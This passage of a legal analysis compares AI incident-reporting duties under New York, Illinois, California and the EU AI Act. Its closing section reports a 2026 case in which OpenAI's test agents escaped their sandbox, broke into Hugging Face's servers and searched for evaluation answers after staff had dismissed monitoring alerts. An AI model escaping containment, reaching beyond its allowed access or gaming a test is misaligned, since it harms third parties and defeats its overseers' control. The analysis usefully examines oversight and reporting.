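The earlier start of the reporting period in New York and Illinois could matter as much as the shorter deadline. A developer in California might argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, a customer's complaint with convincing logs could give the developer enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, and the 72 hours would start then.

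### New York's change of course

New York's legislature passed a rather different RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also had a test for distilled models, which are smaller "student" models trained to imitate a larger "teacher". Distillation can give the student much of the teacher's ability for far less compute.

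The list of incidents was also longer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* mentions the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced the new article with a text close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

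Dropping the cost test widened the law slightly. As computing gets cheaper, a developer might train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the final act would cover it. Dropping the distillation test narrowed the law, because the final text doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total for a student model distilled from it. California's law has the same gap. Curl warns that a developer could train a large teacher and distil it into a capable model below the compute threshold. The teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but it wouldn't have to report an incident that involved only the student.

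The final act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A landlord in Buffalo who runs an agent on a frontier model may bring the model within the act's scope, but the duty to report still falls on the developer. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

Registration mainly identifies the large developers. Each must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a share of the new office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day and applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement. Because only large frontier developers have to file one, a business that merely runs such a model should not face the penalty. The Illinois act has nearly the same wording.

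Another clause, which could matter more to customers, preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm. A developer that reports an incident can therefore blame the landlord's settings or the software firm's code. The act does not require the landlord or the firm to submit their own account, though they can do so through the public channel.

The new office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further requirements, including for information after an incident. The act doesn't specify who would have to supply that information, but its existing reporting duties all fall on developers, so rules that covered customers would be a considerable stretch.

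### Illinois's audits and its looser definition

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and many of the law's substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine says these later duties include the risk-management framework and the audits. The incident-reporting section has no later start date, so frontier developers should expect to report from 1 January 2027.

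Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them. In Illinois, the auditor must check compliance with the law's section on frameworks and published reports, including whether a large developer follows its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. The duty to notify the state is in a different section, so an auditor could approve those procedures without checking that every incident was reported to the authorities.

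The start-up with the fine-tuned model has a weaker defence in Illinois. The Illinois act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It omits California's wording about what "the person has used, or intends to use". The start-up could still argue that its own training must have used that much compute. But the specifications include compute from the original training run, and without California's wording it is easier to conclude that the combined total determines who is covered. The start-up could therefore have to report an incident in Illinois but not in California or New York.

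## The EU duty on companies that use high-risk AI systems

Unlike the American laws, which are based on who trained the model, the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems are based on what a system is for, so they can bind a company that has never trained a model.

Such a company's duty to report is in Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Those laws include ones on medical devices, toys and lifts.

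### The steps in Article 26(5)

In the text that the European Commission publishes, the deployer of a high-risk system must do the following:

1. Monitor the system, using the provider's instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider.
2. If there is reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) without undue delay, and suspend use.
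3. On identifying a serious incident, immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority.
4. If the provider can't be reached, take over the provider's own reporting duty under Article 73, "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes.

The deployer must notify the authority of every serious incident, even if the provider responds immediately and promises to handle everything. The provider then files its own, fuller report, so the authority should hear about each incident twice.

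The duty to report a risk can cover a near miss, but only if the danger could arise from following the system's instructions. An employer that ignored the instructions and narrowly avoided a disaster might have nothing to report. Article 26(5) does not apply this condition to the duty to report a serious incident.

The Act requires deployers to suspend use of a system only in connection with a risk. In practice, a serious incident during normal use will nearly always give the deployer reason to think the risk continues.

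The duty begins only when the deployer has "identified" a serious incident. This is a weakness because discrimination, unlike a burst pipe, may show up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The monitoring duty should stop deployers from choosing not to look for incidents, but a deployer following instructions that lack detail will probably find little. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months so that investigators can use them later.

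A deployer that skips these steps can face a penalty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires EU countries to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches by deployers and other operators.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

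- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are undefined or vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is meant to make them more precise. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026, so the draft's interpretations could still change.

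Under the draft, a condition that requires hospital treatment is serious harm to health, so the tenant's hypothermia in the boiler example would qualify. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical facilities or if essential records are permanently lost.

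The draft narrows the reporting duty most for breaches of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require these breaches to be "serious", although it requires this of the other kinds of harm. The Commission nevertheless wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because it fears authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

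A single unlawful rejection would probably not count under the draft, though it could under the wording of the Act. The draft isn't entirely consistent on this, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, who is then denied a loan. A court could reject the draft's large-scale requirement, because guidance can't change the Act.

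### Indirect causes

An AI system often harms someone through a human decision. Under the Commission's draft, the system's error is still a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, in the same form without the error.

For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose a treatment that harms the patient, the event can still be a serious incident even though the doctor made the decision. The same applies when an employer considers only the applications that pass an AI tool's first check. Otherwise, the employer might argue that its staff, not the software, chose whom to reject.

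The European Commission would count an incident, whether the system caused it directly or indirectly, only if people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This would exclude incidents caused by unexpected misuse or unexpected user errors. For example, a busy recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading the applications is probably making a foreseeable mistake, but one who loads the selection criteria for a completely different job may not be. The limit makes sense for a provider, which can't be responsible for everything its customers do, but it also means that a deployer may not have to report harm caused by its own unforeseeable mistakes.

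### Deadlines

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider these maximum periods, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The Commission's draft applies the two-day limit to such a breach only if it is also a serious incident.

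The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if the deadline is later. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link to the system. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

Some websites get these rules wrong. The plain-language summary in INNOQ's *Article 73* gives deadlines of two days for deaths and ten days for other serious incidents. Article 73(3) sets the two-day limit, but Agent Liability EU, a guide for deployers, mistakenly describes it as a separate reporting duty for public authorities and some other deployers.

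The deployer has much less time for its own notices. The Act requires them "immediately", which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. The draft also treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, but doesn't specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer. The Commission left space in the draft for other cases, and a provider that has gone out of business would be an obvious one to add.

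The Act is unclear about whose knowledge starts the longer periods. It counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that the provider's time starts as soon as the deployer knows, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider could use up most of the 15 days. The more natural reading is that the deployer's knowledge matters when the deployer has taken over the report. The draft supports this reading, since it describes the provider's duty as starting mostly from the provider's own awareness.

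After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer that has taken over the duty can preserve the logs and stop using the system, but it usually can't examine or repair a vendor's model. The words "mutatis mutandis" presumably excuse it from what it can't do, though neither the Act nor the draft explains how far this goes.

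The provider normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Since July 2026, amendments by the European Parliament and Council have made an exception for many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. Ordinary customers remain under national supervision, so a provider and an employer that uses its system may report the same hiring incident to different authorities.

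### A hiring tool that rejects applicants unlawfully

Suppose a Portuguese hotel chain buys a tool that screens job applications. A Dutch vendor first put the tool on the EU market in January 2028, after the rules for hiring systems began to apply. The vendor didn't develop the underlying model.

On 1 March 2028, a recruiter notices that almost no applicants with African surnames reach the interview stage. The chain has followed the vendor's instructions. It now has reason to think that the tool may threaten a fundamental right, although nobody has proved discrimination. It should inform the vendor and the Portuguese authority without undue delay and stop using the tool.

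At 10 a.m. on Monday 6 March, the chain finishes reviewing the logs and finds that the tool rejected 300 qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. The chain has now identified a serious incident. It emails the vendor at 11 a.m., and then informs the authority and any importer or distributor. Under the draft, it has until 10 a.m. on Tuesday to send all these notices.

What happens next depends on the vendor:

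- If the vendor answers on Monday, the vendor must file the Article 73 report by 21 March at the latest, 15 days after it learned of the incident. The logs already make a causal link likely, so it should probably report much sooner.
- If the vendor hasn't answered by 11 a.m. on Tuesday, the chain must file the report itself. The final date is still 21 March, because the chain also became aware on 6 March.

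The deadline would be much earlier if the chain had used the tool in Portugal, Spain and France at the same time and found the same pattern in all three. This could be a widespread infringement, since one operator would be committing the same unlawful practice in three member states. The report would then be due by 8 March. If the vendor did not reply, the chain would learn only on Tuesday morning that it had to file the report, and would have about a day to do so. A cautious employer would start drafting the report when it first wrote to the vendor.

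Article 26(5) doesn't require the chain to tell the 300 applicants what happened. Another paragraph of Article 26 requires it to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them, but this notice needn't mention that the system failed. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, may give the applicants further rights.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

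A deployer can lose the benefit of having a provider above it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk
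- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

The company then has the provider's duties, including reporting serious incidents under Article 73. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

These tests do not depend on training compute. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's purpose. A few hours of further training could count as a substantial modification, while a much larger planned update might not.

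The third route is probably the easiest to take by accident. For example, an HR manager might start using a general office chatbot to rank applicants. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If none of these mentions recruitment, the employer has arguably changed the purpose and become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The employer could object that it only used the chatbot and did not modify it. The July 2026 amendments call for Commission guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which might settle this, but set no date for the guidelines.

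An employer in this position may need the chatbot company's help to investigate an incident. The amended Article 25 requires the chatbot company, as the original provider, to supply enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access. But these duties don't apply if the company clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could therefore avoid them by adding a sentence to its terms, and the employer would have to report on a system it can't examine.

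Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company that supplies its AI model, covering the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The two companies could use this agreement to pass news of incidents to the model's developer, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to.

### Systems and sectors outside the full duty

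Most AI systems are not high-risk. When it prepared the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. A company that uses a system that is not high-risk has no duty under Article 26(5), however serious the harm.

The boiler agent is probably not high-risk either. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of heating, but only as part of critical infrastructure, and one landlord's boilers probably don't qualify. It is also unclear whether the agent is a safety component. Under the July 2026 amendments, a system used solely for purposes such as automation or improving performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The agent's job was to save fuel, but it may still count as a safety component because its failure put a tenant in hospital.

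If the agent is not high-risk, the landlord doesn't have to report the tenant's hypothermia under the Act, even though the injury is serious enough to qualify. The hotel chain, however, does have to report a hiring tool that injured nobody. The result might differ if a manufacturer built the agent into a boiler as a safety component, because the product rules could make that system high-risk.

The duty is also narrower where other EU laws already require reports. If a provider of an Annex III system is subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73(9) limits its AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Medical devices have a similar exception. In one of the draft's examples, an electricity company's AI system repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas during shortages. The sector's regulator would deal with the power cuts, but the discrimination would still have to be reported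 under the AI Act.

The European Commission's draft seems to apply this exception more widely than the Act does. Article 73(9) refers to providers subject to equivalent rules, but the draft would apply the exception to whole sectors, such as water and electricity. In those sectors, the existing duty often falls on the utility, which may only be the deployer of software bought from another company. Article 26(5) has no matching exception, so on its wording the utility must still tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority about a death, even if the vendor doesn't have to file a full report.

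For cars, aircraft and some other products, the Act leaves incident reporting entirely to the laws on those products. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group. The Commission must write requirements for AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect a list of provisions from the AI Act. The list includes Article 73 but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty. A factory that only uses an AI-controlled machine may therefore never have an equivalent duty.

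### The postponed start

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

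The postponement covers Articles 25 and 26 but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for that article. The provider's reporting duty has therefore formally started, but it probably has no practical effect yet, because the amendments also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

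Many deployers will have no duty even after the new dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold later. If a vendor first sold a hiring tool in 2026 and kept the same design, a hotel chain that first bought the tool in 2029 would have no duty to report that the tool discriminates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

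## The EU threshold for general-purpose models and those who modify them

Chapter V of the AI Act covers the general-purpose models that many high-risk systems are built on. Its duties depend mostly on training compute, whereas the duties on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. Chapter V's rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and bind only a model's provider, normally the company that trained it. A company that changes someone else's model enough can also become a provider, and it must then report serious incidents if the model is in the EU's top tier.

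### The 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. That definition is hard to apply with confidence, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 operations. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

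The test can be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a smaller model can be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the threshold because it decided that several of the small models it had used as examples, which were academic research projects, were unrepresentative.

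A "general-purpose model with systemic risk" is one with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This resembles the G7's circular definition of advanced AI, but the EU also sets a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

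Under Chapter V, only providers in the higher tier must report serious incidents. A company whose model took 5×10^24 operations to train therefore has no such duty unless the Commission moves the model into the higher tier. Providers in the higher tier must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it.

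Nearly all compute that improves the model counts toward the 10^25 threshold, including later fine-tuning. So does the compute used to generate private synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the compute used to train a teacher model. A distilled model may therefore fall below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it. California's law has a similar gap, but the EU can close it in individual cases by designating the smaller model.

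Neither threshold appears to have changed in 2026. The text of Article 51 as amended on 27 July still has the 10^25 figure, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

There does not seem to be a public count from 2026 of models above the 10^25 threshold. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they wrote the code for only about 5 to 15 providers and urges the Commission to consider raising the threshold.

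### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission months before the model is finished.

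The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with dangerous capabilities and good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing.

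The provider must comply with the higher-tier rules while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

This argument should become easier to make as a model ages, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 1.2×10^25 operations would have been among the largest when the Act passed in 2024. A company releasing such a model in December 2026 could plausibly show that the model was well behind the most advanced ones. Until it does, the company has the same duty to report incidents as the largest developers.

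### Designating a smaller model

The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 into the higher tier if it decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel also supports enforcement, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

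The first three, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The annex also lists:

- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
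- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- its number of registered end users

The European Commission says that autonomy and tool use could be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Under the criteria on reach, a modest model could qualify partly because so many businesses depend on it. Those businesses would not take on any new duties. The provider would have to report incidents from the moment it learned of the designation, and after six months it could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons.

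### What a provider must report

Article 55 requires providers in the higher tier to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

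The European Commission applies the Act's definition of a serious incident to models, so the same harms count if a model directly or indirectly leads to them. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its physical infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt. If a thief copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, the developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office but would not have to report it to California.

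The reporting duty in Chapter V doesn't depend on whether the AI system was high-risk, which could matter in the boiler case. The landlord probably has no duty to report the tenant's hypothermia because the heating agent isn't high-risk. But if the agent ran on a model in the higher tier, the model's provider might have to report the hypothermia. The provider could argue that the outdated list or the software firm's code was at fault, though the words "directly or indirectly" weaken that argument.

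Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail.

A provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model it put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats all versions a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so this later deadline can cover a version the provider releases today under a new name.

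### Companies that buy, host or integrate a model

Chapter V has no category for deployers. In the European Commission's example, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market isn't the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies with the Act. A platform that hosts a model isn't its provider either, because the provider is the developer that uploaded it.

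A company can nevertheless become a provider without training anything, for example by paying another firm to develop a model and then marketing it under its own name. Or suppose a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a software firm builds the model into a heating agent and sells the agent in Portugal anyway. The Commission would consider the software firm the model's provider. If the model was in the higher tier, the firm would have to report serious incidents involving the model, even though it might know very little about how the model worked.

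### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's answer is that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original took 6×10^25 operations, the threshold for the modifier is

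6×10^25 ÷ 3 = 2×10^25 operations.

Suppose that this original has 500 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6×10^25 operations under the usual formula. A modifier that trains all the parameters would need more than about 6.7 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, enough text to fill several hundred books, would take

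6 × (5×10^11) × 10^8 = 3×10^20 operations.

That is about 1/67,000 of the threshold. Even with a hundred times as much text, the figure would be below 1%. The European Commission says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and its guidelines describe the rule as aimed mainly at the future, when companies may use more compute for modifications.

The Commission made the threshold relative because a given amount of extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A company could exceed a fixed threshold merely by choosing a larger model to fine-tune.

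A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If it can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That is about 3.3×10^24 operations if the original is in the higher tier, and about 3.3×10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. The following cases show how the rule works:

| Original model | Modifier's own compute | Threshold for the modifier | Result |
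|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^25 | 3×10^20 | 2×10^25 | Not a provider |
| 6×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2×10^25 | Provider, must report serious incidents |
| 3×10^26 | 10^23 | 10^26 | Not a provider |
| Unknown, in the higher tier | 5×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | Provider, must report serious incidents |
| Unknown, ordinary general-purpose model | 5×10^22 | 3.3×10^22 | Provider, normally no duty to report incidents |

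The third case is the start-up whose position under California's law is uncertain. In the EU it is a thousand times below the threshold.

Under the fallback, a company that modifies a model can become a provider just because it doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it uses 5×10^24 operations to modify a model in the higher tier and can't find out the original compute, it becomes a provider. If it learns that the original took 6×10^25 operations, it is well below the threshold. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore create duties for its customers, though only for the few that do this much training.

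The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2×10^24 more. The total of 1.1×10^25 would normally put a model in the higher tier. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the test, and the first company's model is still below 10^25. Probably neither company would have to report incidents. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative and its guidelines require a case-by-case assessment. This flexibility might also let it cover a modification that uses little compute but removes a model's safeguards.

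Many developers let customers fine-tune models through an online service while keeping the weights themselves, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, so the developer may count as the modifier.

### What the new provider has to do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties are mostly limited to its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added.

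If the original model was in the higher tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The guidelines limit the documentation duties to the modification, but they don't limit these heavier duties in the same way.

The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The guidelines don't state it outright, but this suggests that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller changes and probably remains responsible for reporting incidents involving lightly fine-tuned copies.

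### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with Article 55. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies the deadlines that the article lacks:

| Event that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Latest initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
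| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These periods match the main ones for providers of high-risk systems, with an extra one for cybersecurity. A reasonably likely connection between the signatory's model and the event is enough, even without proof that the model caused it. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If the tenant went to hospital on 5 January but the model's developer learned of the agent's role only on 20 January, the developer would have until 4 February. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

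The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the response, and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks. It must file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its records for at least five years.

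A near miss doesn't require its own report. But when a signatory reports a serious incident, it must include any related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn that a model had nearly caused the same accident many times only after the accident had happened.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign aren't bound by the Code's deadlines, but they still have to comply with Article 55. They must show that their own methods are adequate and may face more requests for information.

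### How downstream companies can report

A developer often can't see what happens on its customers' premises, so the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in other sources, including police and media reports, social media and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for modifiers, software firms, users and others to report incidents to the developer or the authorities, but they only have to tell these parties about direct reporting channels "if available".

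Downstream companies don't have to use the channels, because the Code binds only its signatories and Article 55 binds only providers of models in the higher tier. The landlord could ignore the developer's notice about its incident inbox. The Code leaves separate duties under Article 73 in place, so the provider of a high-risk system will have to report to the authorities once those rules take effect. The hotel chain in the hiring example will also have to tell its vendor and the authority about the discrimination, but Article 26(5) doesn't require it to tell the developer of the underlying model.

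The Act gives the software firm one formal route to the AI Office, which is to complain as a "downstream provider" that the model's developer has broken the rules in Chapter V. The firm has to give reasons for alleging a breach, so an accident alone might not be enough. The landlord, which only uses the finished agent, doesn't have this right. If both stay silent, the developer's 15 days won't start until it learns from another source that its model was involved.

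## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. The breach is a good test of the reporting rules because OpenAI trains frontier models, while Hugging Face mostly hosts models that others have trained. California officials said OpenAI didn't have to report it. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

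### Who noticed and who told whom

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped and searched for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

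The break-in happened over a weekend, probably the weekend of 11 July. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion.

Hugging Face was also the first to publish an account of the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had powered the agents. It advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties "as required".

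OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note, says OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. These accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents escaping since May but may not have connected this with Hugging Face until Hugging Face went public.

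Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. It also informed the vendor whose flawed software the agents had exploited, and said it was notifying the owners of other services where the agents had used exposed credentials. In the Hugging Face incident alone, the agents used four accounts on four such services.

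### Why California did not require a report

The state Assembly held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already reached a similar but less certain view in July. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident apply to the breach roughly as follows:

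| Kind of incident | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their theft, resulting in death or injury | No. Nobody suffered an injury. |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but again nobody suffered an injury. |
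| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly. |

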